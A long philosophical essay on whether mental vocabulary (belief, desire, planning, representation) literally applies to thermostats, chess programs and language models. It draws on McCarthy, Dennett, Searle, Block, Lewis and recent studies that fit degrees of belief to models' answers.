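# Do machines represent, plan, decide and think, or do we only describe them that way?

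## What is in dispute when we say that a machine plans, decides or represents?

People often describe computers in mental vocabulary, meaning words that first applied to people's minds. They say that a navigation app plans a route, a bank's software decides on a loan, a chess program represents the board, or a chatbot thinks before it answers. Some philosophers and computer scientists take such sentences to state facts about the machine, while others think they are only a convenient way for an observer to talk. The disagreement is about as old as the electronic computer (Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think dates from 1950). It has become more pressing with language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, because the researchers who build and test them use mental vocabulary all the time.

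Philosophers call it an ascription when someone says that a system has a mental state or does something mental. A useful first example is an ascription to a device so simple that nobody disputes how it works.

### A thermostat, described twice

An old-fashioned wall thermostat is set to 20 degrees. Its sensor is a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. UCSB Physics' *Bimetallic strip* describes a design in which the strip forms a spiral, with one end connected to the dial and a power source and the other near a contact that leads to the furnace's control board. When the room cools, the strip bends until it touches the contact, current flows, and the furnace comes on. When the room warms, the strip moves away and the furnace stops.

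Here are the same events in mental vocabulary. The thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. It believes the room is too cold, so it turns on the heat. This is shorter, and it also fits a thermostat with an electronic sensor, for which the physical description would need rewriting from the start. (That advantage struck the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, who credited thermostats with three beliefs and a goal, partly as a provocation.)

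A candle under a thermostat can heat its metal strip to 23 degrees while the room is at 14, so the furnace stays off. In mental vocabulary, the thermostat wrongly believes that the room is warm. A purely physical description has no place for this error, because the strip bent exactly as much as a strip at 23 degrees should. Much of the argument about machines concerns where that error comes from.

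### Four readings of one sentence

Taken literally, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" means that the thermostat has the same property that "want" names in a person who wants the room warm. The person has much else besides, but the two would share this property, just as a puddle and the Pacific are both literally water. Many people would take the sentence literally and say that it is false. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on language models, argues that when scientists ascribe mental states to these models, we should read the scientists' words literally by default, unless someone can offer a more plausible account of what they mean.

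Or the speaker may be using the word in a thinner, technical sense. An engineer could stipulate that a system "wants" a value if it acts to bring what it measures closer to that value. The sentence is then true of the thermostat, but little follows from it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2026) takes a similar approach in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he argues that language models are at least "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He can then make definite claims about the models without first settling whether they have beliefs of the ordinary kind.

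Someone who says metaphorically that a thermostat wants something uses "want" in its ordinary sense but doesn't think the thermostat really wants anything. Calling an old car thirsty is similar. Such remarks are useful, but the speaker will readily withdraw them if challenged.

On the harshest reading, the sentence is nonsense rather than false. Looking more closely at the number seven, for example, could not correct the statement "The number seven is jealous." *Pieces of Mind*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher Carrie Figdor, attributes a view of this sort to the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, who object to using psychological words outside the human case. In *1. The Problem*, Figdor sorts readings of biologists' sentences about flies and plants in much the same way.

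One way to tell which reading a speaker intends is to see what the speaker infers from it. A person who wants a warm room and finds the furnace dead will look for a sweater or phone for a repair, while the thermostat just keeps its contact closed. That difference is no objection to someone who was using "wants" by the engineer's definition or as a metaphor. Someone who meant it literally must either say that wanting doesn't require such resourcefulness or admit that the sentence was false. People make a mistake when they use a word in the thin sense and then draw conclusions that only the literal sense would support. For example, a bank's software "decides" on loans in the sense that it outputs "approve" or "refuse", but it doesn't follow that anything in the software weighed the applicant's case.

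### Aboutness and error

The false belief about the warm room is *about* the room, and philosophers call this property intentionality. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. Intentions have this property, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears, so the term misleads people who think it refers specifically to doing things on purpose. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, held that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. This is one reason arguments about machine minds so often turn into arguments about aboutness.

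It is an odd relation because its object need not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* points out that if Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, whereas a reader can love Anna Karenina, who doesn't. This is possible because a state has content, which is how it represents the world as being and therefore what would make it correct or incorrect. The content of the thermostat's supposed belief is that the room is warm, so the belief is incorrect if the room is at 14 degrees.

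Representing something takes more than a reliable connection to it. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, so its height carries information about the temperature. But if a law of nature ties temperature to air pressure, the height also carries information about pressure, and nothing about the mercury makes its height represent one rather than the other. A person, by contrast, can have a belief about the temperature without having one about the pressure. Information in this sense also can't be false, since it exists only where the connection holds, so a theory that starts from it has trouble explaining misrepresentation. The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposes that something can misrepresent only if it has a function that it can fail to perform.

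Beliefs and wants also relate to the world in opposite directions, which Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated with a shopping list. A shopper fills a basket to match a list, while a detective follows and writes down what goes into the basket. If list and basket differ, the shopper should change the basket and the detective should change the list. In the thermostat, the dial works like the shopper's list, because the furnace runs until the room reaches the temperature set on it. The strip works like the detective's list, because it is supposed to track the room's temperature.

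### What a thing has anyway

But who decides what a thing is supposed to do? In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle distinguishes features a thing has on its own from those it has only in relation to someone who uses or describes it. Hearts pump blood whether or not anybody has a word for pumping. A rock in the woods might be shaped exactly like a chair, but it doesn't function as one until somebody uses it or regards it as a chair. Being a chair or being money is therefore observer-relative.

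The thermostat's strip bends and affects the furnace regardless of how anyone interprets it. The numeral 20 on the dial, however, means 20 degrees because people read it that way. The thermostat's error when a candle warms the strip arguably depends on people too, since the manufacturer gave the strip the job of tracking the temperature of the room's air. Without the manufacturer and the householder, there would perhaps be only a warm strip near a candle. By contrast, a woman who misjudges the temperature of a room seems to be wrong regardless of what anyone else thinks or intends.

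A claim can be literally true and still observer-relative. A banknote is literally worth twenty euros, but only because people treat it that way. So the choice among the four readings is separate from the question of observer-relativity. One could hold that a thermostat literally represents the temperature, but only relative to its users. Aboutness by itself also doesn't establish a mind, since a sentence in a book is about something but the book has no thoughts. The philosopher Grindrod uses Millikan's theory of language to argue that a language model's words are about the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if he is right, the theory leaves open whether the model has any mental properties.

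### What the four words ask of a person

Ordinary usage is loose, and one could quarrel with any of what follows at the edges. Still, tests of machines need something to measure.

A woman who believes that her train leaves at 9:15 is representing its departure time. She has an internal state that stands for something outside her, and the state is wrong if the train leaves at 9:05. To tell whether a machine represents something, we should look for a state that can be wrong in this way.

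The evening before, she plans how to reach the station. She considers two futures that may never happen, one with a slow bus and one with an expensive taxi. She compares them, and her first step, setting an alarm for seven, depends on what comes later in the one she prefers. Doing useful things in a useful order is not enough for planning, because a row of dominoes can do that too.

When a person decides between a bus and a taxi, both are open to her until something about her, such as what she wants or what she thinks a taxi costs, rules one out. McCarthy proposed a roughly similar test for calling a machine's output a deliberate action: the output would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. A sneeze fails this test because it doesn't depend on what the person intends. McCarthy also recognized that the "if" has a definite meaning only within a theory that treats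 intentions as a separate part, one we can imagine changing while everything else stays fixed, and that the world may not be divided up that way.

Thinking, in the sense that matters here, means moving from one state to another for a reason. Suppose a woman sees rain, remembers that the bus runs late in the rain, and concludes that she should take a taxi. The first two states support the conclusion, and she reaches it because they do. If the rain instead reminds her of a holiday in Wales, seeing the rain causes the memory but doesn't give her a reason for it.

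The thermostat meets few of these standards. It may represent the temperature, if the error over the candle is the device's own. But nothing in it stands for a future course of events, let alone for two that it could compare. The bent strip causes the furnace to start, but it isn't anyone's reason for starting it. Chess programs and language models are harder to rule out by these standards.

### Levels, and how a language model works

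A full physical account of a machine doesn't rule out other true accounts of it. McCarthy's example is the computer. The chemistry of a transistor gives it certain electrical properties, engineers combine transistors into logic elements, and the logic elements carry out the machine's instructions. A programmer can write in a convenient language without knowing about any of this. These are levels of description, and saying "the program is sorting the list" doesn't conflict with reporting the voltages. The vision scientist David Marr drew a related distinction between the task a system performs, the procedure it uses and the hardware that carries out the procedure.

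Mental vocabulary may be one more level of description. McCarthy thought it was a useful one, but he noticed that a programmer can ignore the transistors completely because the values of the program's variables determine the outcome, whereas beliefs and goals never determine so tightly what a system will do next, even when the machinery underneath is deterministic. He saw no reason in this to give up the vocabulary, but a sceptic could take the same looseness as a sign that beliefs and goals are only a rough summary of the machinery.

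We can describe a language model at a level below the mental one, as a series of calculations. A program cuts the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list at every position, using the lists at earlier positions, so the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "loan". Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations. From the activations at the last position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", the likely token is "Paris". The program picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process on the longer text. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these rounds.

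The layers' calculations depend on billions of adjustable numbers, the model's weights. In training, an automatic procedure runs the model on existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. Developers usually train the model further by rewarding good conversation, correct answers after written-out reasoning, or successful use of tools such as a search engine. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and only the text and the activations change. A claim that a model plans or thinks could therefore be about its activations, the text it writes, or the larger program that runs its tools, and evidence about one of these isn't automatically evidence about another.

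The computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. An outline of the mechanism is a good corrective, but it doesn't decide the matter. "It predicts the next token" describes what comes out of each round and leaves open what the layers do to arrive at it, much as "she moves her pen" leaves open whether she is doing sums. The outline does sharpen one doubt, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, and try to answer, under the name of symbol grounding. If only strings of text go in, how can anything inside be about the world? (Many current models take in images as well, which complicates the question without obviously removing it.)

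### Where consciousness comes in

The definitions of the four words given above do not include feeling. Some philosophers think we can study whether a program plans without knowing whether it is phenomenally conscious, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be that program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) calls these philosophers separatists, because they hold that consciousness and aboutness are different things and that neither explains the other.

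Supporters of the phenomenal intentionality theory can't separate the question of whether a machine's states are about anything from the question of whether the machine is conscious. They hold that some aboutness consists in conscious experience and that all other aboutness derives from it at least in part. Searle's version is especially strict, since he counts no state as genuinely mental unless it is available to consciousness. If he is right, an unconscious machine has no beliefs, however well it behaves. Beliefs like "grass is green" are awkward for the theory because people keep them while asleep. Searle answers that such a belief is a disposition to have the corresponding conscious thought. Uriah Kriegel, another supporter, says a state that isn't conscious can be about something if an ideal interpreter, who is conscious, would read it that way. It isn't obvious that this would exclude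 machines.

Other philosophers, the reductive representationalists, instead explain conscious experience as a special kind of representing. On their view, we would have to show that a machine represents before we could show that it is conscious.

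## Is a mental description correct if it predicts what the machine does?

Many people who use mental vocabulary for machines would defend it on the grounds that it helps them predict what the machines do, without any theory of aboutness or consciousness. If you assume that a chess program wants to keep its rook, you can predict which moves it will avoid. This kind of success might be evidence that the program has beliefs and desires, as a fever is evidence of an infection. Interpretationists hold a stronger view, that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains or predicts its behaviour well enough. On their view, having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way, so there is no further fact about whether the system really has them.

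### McCarthy's rules for ascribing beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy calls an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person. He calls it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour or repair it. An ascription can therefore be legitimate but almost useless, as in his example of a thermostat. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He grants that anyone can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it.

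Ascribing beliefs to thermostats was more useful when the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. Neither was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. Thinking in terms of beliefs gave him a short list of possible faults to check before anyone took anything apart.

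McCarthy argues that attributing beliefs to a program can be useful even to someone who has its complete listing and could in principle simulate it instead. His reasons are that we usually can't observe the program's current state, that the simulation might run a billion times too slowly, and that no finite number of simulations would establish a general statement about how the program behaves.

To avoid ascribing beliefs to everything, McCarthy judges a whole set of beliefs at once. The set should include the obvious consequences of its members, stay fairly consistent and change sensibly as observations come in, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets explain the same behaviour, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs. He would therefore ascribe no beliefs to a stone, since it does nothing that needs explaining. He doubts that radically different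 sets would work equally well for any system of practical interest. He compares the task to breaking a cipher, where a very short message may have two sensible solutions but a long one almost never does.

He also had to explain how a belief or an intention could be well defined if nothing in the circuitry obviously corresponds to it. He proposed defining such things relative to an approximate theory. A detailed theory describes the machine's complete state, *s*, while the approximate theory describes a simplified state, *s′*. Wherever the approximate theory applies, each *s* has a corresponding *s′*. Some quantities in the approximate theory match quantities in the detailed one, but others, such as what the machine intends, may have no natural match, and any definition of them in terms of *s* would look arbitrary.

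McCarthy illustrates this with a quantity *u* that depends on *x*, *y* and *z*. It equals 3 when all of them are 1, and 5 when *x* is 2 and the others are 1. Within the theory, *u* would have been 5 if *x* had been 2. But in the world, whatever changed *x* might also have changed *y*, and then *u* might not have been 5. The same applies to his test for a deliberate action, which depends on what the machine would have done with different intentions.

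McCarthy can say that the thermostat's belief is plainly true or false within a theory of its beliefs, but we still need a reason to accept the theory. Two ski instructors can use a film to settle whether a student fell because he didn't bend his knees, because both accept roughly the same theory of skiing. Whether they should accept that theory is a separate question. The reasons McCarthy gives for accepting his theory are mostly about its usefulness, and a critic could agree that it is useful but doubt that usefulness makes it true.

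### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a mental description is true if it has the right sort of predictive success. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. The first, the physical stance, uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. A cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The second, the design stance, assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction can fail if the clock doesn't work as designed.

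When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, but only a handful are worth considering, so this method rules out most of them even when it can't identify a single move. Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour we can reliably and abundantly predict in this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

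He raises an obvious objection to his own view. We could describe the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This description predicts that the lectern will stay put, and it does. If predicting correctly is enough to show belief, everything has beliefs.

Dennett answers that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict the lectern, because we already knew it would stay where it was and made up beliefs to fit. With people, animals and many computers, it is often the only practical way to predict what they will do. However, this makes belief sound like a product of our ignorance, because a clever enough engineer can predict a thermostat without the intentional stance, and a clever enough physicist might be able to predict us without it too.

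To answer this worry, Dennett uses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict everything we do from the motions of particles. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone. But he could have placed the order with countless other finger movements, or by speaking different words, and the market would have responded the same way. Dennett argues that Martians who don't see this have missed something real, however good their physics is. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact.

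Dennett's example of Mrs. Gardner's telephone call shows how much calculation the intentional stance can save. She learns that her husband will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, so she asks him to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian using physics alone would have to calculate every turn and near-collision along the way to make the same prediction.

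### When is a pattern really there?

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the idea more precise with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produces five black bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white" is much shorter. If some dots are the wrong color, the description must also list those exceptions. It takes about ten bits to name one dot out of 900, so nine exceptions add only about 90 bits, and the description is still much shorter than the full list. With enough exceptions, the description is no longer shorter, and the pattern of bars no longer exists.

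Dennett says that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if no one can come up with that description. In one of his examples, dots form a row of bars. Creatures with different eyes might miss the bars, and people would miss them if the same dots came as a string of code, but the shorter description would still exist. He takes beliefs to be real in something like the way that centres of gravity are. A centre of gravity is only a point, but it is useful in physics. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

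Even if a mental description predicts what a machine does, we may not know how the machine does it. Two sorting programs can use different methods and return identical lists. The lists have a real pattern, but we could not work out from a description of the lists alone which method produced them. Dennett accepts a similar limit for people. He considers it beyond doubt that behaviour has the pattern we describe in terms of beliefs. He treats it as a further empirical question whether the brain contains a matching pattern, with a separate internal state for each belief.

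When a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, two interpretations of the pattern may predict their behavior about equally well, and Dennett thinks there may then be no fact about exactly what the person believes. The problem is much worse for simple devices. The thermostat's control unit could just as well regulate the water in a tank, so very little makes its state about heat rather than water. If we gave it an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs that the same device could do, and make it less arbitrary to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett thinks the thermostat differs from us enormously, but only in degree.

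### A wish that no part of the program contains

Elsewhere, Dennett recounts how the designer of a chess program said that a rival program wanted to get its queen out early. This was useful to know because an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to the statement "get the queen out early". The tendency came from parts working together that each had other functions.

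The designer's remark may have been literally true if a belief or desire only has to be part of the best predictive description of the machine, but it was false, or at best a figure of speech, if a belief or desire has to be a separate state inside the machine. McCarthy was more cautious about chess programs than Dennett. He thought that they have beliefs about particular positions but believe almost no general propositions about chess, and that this explains many of their weaknesses. He also distinguished believing a law of logic from merely using it.

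His distinction suggests a better test of whether the program has the belief than counting its early queen moves. A person who brings her queen out early because she thinks it helps can stop when she learns that it loses games. She can also advise a friend, or make an exception against an opponent who is good at trapping queens. If the program does none of this, then ascribing her belief to it predicts one habit correctly and many other things wrongly. An interpretationist could reasonably respond by ascribing a mental state that implies fewer of these abilities.

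A mechanical description may predict better than a mental one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the program scores each position by how many squares its pieces attack. It brings its queen out because a queen in the open attacks many squares. "It likes to attack many squares" and "its score counts attacked squares" are about equally short, but we can also use the second to predict when the queen will stay at home. The mechanical description therefore predicts better than the original remark about wanting the queen out, and is no harder to use.

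### One number behind sixteen answers

A few good predictions about a chess program or a thermostat only weakly support a general claim. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the interpretationist's idea on nine language models. They examined whether a single number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for its answers to many different questions about the same case.

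In one case, researchers asked each model how likely a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure was to have chronic kidney disease, whether he should be screened for it, and whether to accept various bets on it. If something like a belief produces the answers, they should be consistent. A model that gives the disease a very low probability shouldn't also accept a bet that is worth taking only if the man is quite likely to have it.

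Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. One domain was kidney disease. In the other two, the models judged whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Three of the questions asked for a likelihood, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Of these, one added no further information, four gave a probability at which to act, four offered bets, and four specified how much worse it would be to miss a true case than to raise a false alarm.

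These last twelve questions came in matching sets, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and one third. For example, someone who cares only about the average result should make the same choice whether they are told to "act if the probability is at least one third", offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, or told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

The number *z*, from 0 to 1, stands for the model's degree of belief. A single number can encode any behaviour if the rules for reading it are complicated enough, so Smolin and Wilder required simple rules to guard against something like the lectern problem. As *z* rises, the model must become more likely to take the action that suits the event, and its reported probability must on average equal *z*. They fitted the rules on one group of cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood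 answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse.

One measure of success was how often the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models did much worse. The nine models tested were GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and three sizes of Gemma 3. Letting each model have two numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible rules, made no detectable difference. For the best models, the answer to "how probable is it?" alone achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined.

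The weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes when the question was framed as a bet than when it was framed as a threshold. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion rather than confusion. Either way, GPT-5.6 Terra mostly treated the equivalent questions alike and acted close to the thresholds in its instructions, while Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B did so less.

#### Predicting unfamiliar questions

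The most demanding tests were what machine-learning researchers call zero-shot, meaning that the fitted rules had to predict a kind of question, or a domain, of which they had seen no examples. For this Smolin and Wilder used one formula for all the thresholds, bets and costs:

logit Pr(*a* = 1) = α + β[logit *z* − logit τ]

Here *a* = 1 means the model's answer is yes, and τ is the threshold stated or implied in the question. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds. β measures how sharply the model responds to the gap between its belief and the threshold, and α is its general tendency to answer yes or no.

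With invented values, suppose that α is 0, β is 3 and *z* is 0.6, so the odds of the event are 1.5 to 1. A threshold of one third has odds of 0.5 to 1. The belief's odds are three times the threshold's, and because β is 3 we cube this, which makes the odds of saying yes 27 to 1, or a probability of about 0.96. Now raise the threshold to 0.75, with odds of 3 to 1. The ratio is one half, its cube is one eighth, and the probability of saying yes is only about 0.11. The belief hasn't changed, only what the question requires of it. (Smolin and Wilder didn't test any threshold as high as 0.75.)

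The researchers fitted the formula on two styles of question and tested it on the third. They then held out domains in the same way, and finally held out a question style and a domain together. For the most capable models, the predicted rankings were close to perfect, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions became markedly less accurate than before. Predictions for the most capable models also became less accurate when Werewolf was the held-out domain and *z* came only from the likelihood answers.

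These tests answer much of the complaint behind the lectern example, because nobody tailored the ascribed belief to the answers it had to predict. I would still be more confident in the result if it covered longer tasks, since all the questions concerned a single decision about a yes-or-no fact. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case where they couldn't read all 16 of a model's answers automatically, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

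It is also unclear what has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the probabilities came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. So some of what *z* measures may belong to one conversation rather than to the model's weights.

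Smolin and Wilder say a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. Searle, for example, would say that the models only behave as if they had beliefs.

### Could a shorter mechanical description do as well?

Suppose a spreadsheet takes a patient's age, weight and medical history, calculates the probability of kidney disease, and answers yes if it exceeds a threshold. With a little arithmetic to convert bets and costs into thresholds, the spreadsheet would pass the kidney test almost perfectly. These steps are also a short and complete mechanical description of it. Passing the test in one domain is therefore a weak criterion for belief, unless we accept that spreadsheets have beliefs too.

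Dennett could accept that the spreadsheet has a very thin belief, as he does for the thermostat. The strong language models have a much wider range, since the same formula works for patients, for players who are lying to each other and for survey experiments, all described in ordinary English. We can't predict which patients a model will recommend for screening just from knowing that it outputs likely tokens, and a complete account of its calculations is long. There might be a moderately short account of how the models arrive at such answers. If researchers found one that predicted as well as *z* does, talk of belief would become less useful.

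For Dennett, a mental description would stay true even if we no longer needed it, because the pattern it describes would still be there, as it is for the Martians who can do without it. But some interpretationists make the comparison with other explanations part of what it is to have a belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, say roughly that ascribing beliefs explains behaviour well only if it is sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and makes sufficiently accurate predictions about a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. A desire for coffee explains why someone buys a cup, because an explanation in terms of her cells would be vastly more complicated. A desire to reach the ground doesn't explain why an apple falls, because gravity is just as simple and predicts more. By this standard, a thermostat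 probably has no beliefs, and whether a language model has them depends partly on what other explanations exist.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block published a famous objection to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined programmers writing down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly, and storing them all in a machine. Each time you type a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. Anyone who ascribed beliefs to this machine could predict its replies as accurately as they could predict a person's. Block concluded that it would have the intelligence of a toaster, because it only looks up its replies.

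Nobody could build Block's table of whole conversations. If only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, a hundred-word conversation would have 10^100 versions, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Dennett similarly points out that complexity grows very quickly as we try to give a system more abilities, and he infers that brains must use compact principles of some kind. The same inference applies to a language model, because its weights could hold only a tiny fraction of Block's table. So if a real machine converses well about almost anything, we can reasonably infer that it does more than look up whole conversations.

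Because Block's machine is impossibly large, successful prediction can still be evidence that a real machine has beliefs. But the size doesn't matter if prediction is meant to define belief. If having beliefs just means being predictable in the right way, Block's machine would have them. An interpretationist can accept this conclusion, though it is hard to believe. Or she can also require something of the machinery, for instance that its internal states play the right causal roles, but then prediction alone no longer settles whether a machine has beliefs.

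I think Block's machine shows another way that prediction can mislead us. Our predictions would succeed because sensible programmers wrote the machine's replies. The pattern we found would be real, but the beliefs behind it would be the programmers'.

### A name that nobody had used before

People also wrote most of the text that language models train on. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues think of the models as a "cultural technology" that passes on what people have said, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald call a version of this view bibliotechnism. In this version, a model has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in its output comes from the people who wrote the training text or the user's prompt.

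Lederman and Mahowald show that models' ability to write new sentences doesn't refute this. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copy still refers to Shakespeare because of its connection to the original. A simple program that swaps names at random could turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever written it, but it is meaningful because the program copied both the name and the sentence structure from people.

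They think invented names are harder to explain. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and then state true facts about them under that name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a part in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had called him that before, so the model can't have copied the connection from its training text.

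Human intentions could still give the model's words their meaning in some other way. The intentions might come from the people who trained the model with feedback, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without such training could also do the task. The model's makers might have intended its words to mean something, just as a thermometer's makers intend its readings to be temperatures, including ones nobody has ever thought of. But then the same story would mean nothing if it came from an identical model that another team built only to measure the probability of sentences, which seems odd. The user might have intended the name to refer to whoever fits the story, but a random process could have generated the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the most promising answer appeals to the reader, who can make sense of the story. Anyone who defends this answer must explain why the same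 words mean nothing when the wind happens to form them in sand.

An interpretationist has a simpler explanation, that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how it will answer further questions about Starlight. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should become more confident that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The size of the change depends on that confidence. Suppose you give interpretationism a 30% chance of being true, and think that, if it is true, examples like this raise the probability that models have such states from 40% to 60%. If the examples make no difference otherwise, your overall probability should rise by only six percentage points. (Lederman and Mahowald think that some other theories of belief would also count the examples as evidence, in which case it would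 rise by more.)

The argument also depends on how well ascribing an intention to GPT-4 predicts what it writes. GPT-4 might have settled on Robespierre before it wrote the name "Marion Starlight". Or it might have written the name, added a plausible first fact, and then kept adding facts that fitted the earlier ones until only Robespierre matched. A researcher could test this by stopping the model just after the name and letting it finish the story a hundred times. If Starlight nearly always turned out to be Robespierre, an intention formed at the start would explain why. If she were sometimes Marie Curie and sometimes Napoleon, ascribing that intention would have led to wrong predictions. Lederman and Mahowald show only one answer, and they acknowledge that establishing how reliably models can do this would take much more work.

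## Does having the same functional role make it the same mental state?

Block's lookup table replies as a sensible person would, but nothing happens inside it that resembles working out a reply. This matters to functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its causal role, meaning what causes it, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with the system's other states. A machine could therefore share our beliefs without sharing our chemistry, but only if it had internal states that interact as beliefs do.

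The requirement about other states separates functionalism from behaviourism, an older view on which wanting coffee is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block repeats a standard objection to behaviourism, that what people do about a desire depends on what they believe. Someone who wants coffee won't go to the kitchen for it unless she believes there is some there.

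### From a Coke machine to a detective story

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that mental states are like the states of an abstract machine. A table describes the machine completely by listing the output and next state for each combination of state and input. Ned Block gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, the machine gives you a Coke if you insert a dime, and stays in that state. If you insert a nickel, it gives you nothing and moves to its second state. There, it gives you a Coke for a nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and then returns to the first state.

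We could call the first state "wanting a dime" and the second "wanting a nickel". The table defines each state only by its connections to inputs, outputs and other states, so the machine could be built from gears or microchips. No functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything, but Putnam's claim about people has the same form, with a much larger table.

Philosophers call this multiple realizability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind. Many philosophers used it to argue against the theory that pain is identical to a certain brain state. Block adds that the argument needs more than a variety of materials, because different materials can share a physical property. Wood and metal, for example, can be at the same temperature because their molecules have the same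 average energy. So the argument also needs the claim that the different things that could follow the same table share no such property.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), the philosopher David Lewis starts from ordinary words instead of machine tables. He imagines a detective in a country house who explains a murder by telling a story about X, Y and Z. In the story, X was once the victim's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X handed Z a lead pipe. The listeners know nothing about X except what they heard in the story. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

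In symbols, T[*x*] is the story with blanks where the three names were. The claim that some trio fits it, ∃*x* T[*x*], is called the story's Ramsey sentence, and the names refer to the only trio that makes T[*x*] true. The trio needn't fit the story perfectly. If the detective says Y went up to the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, he has still identified the right people.

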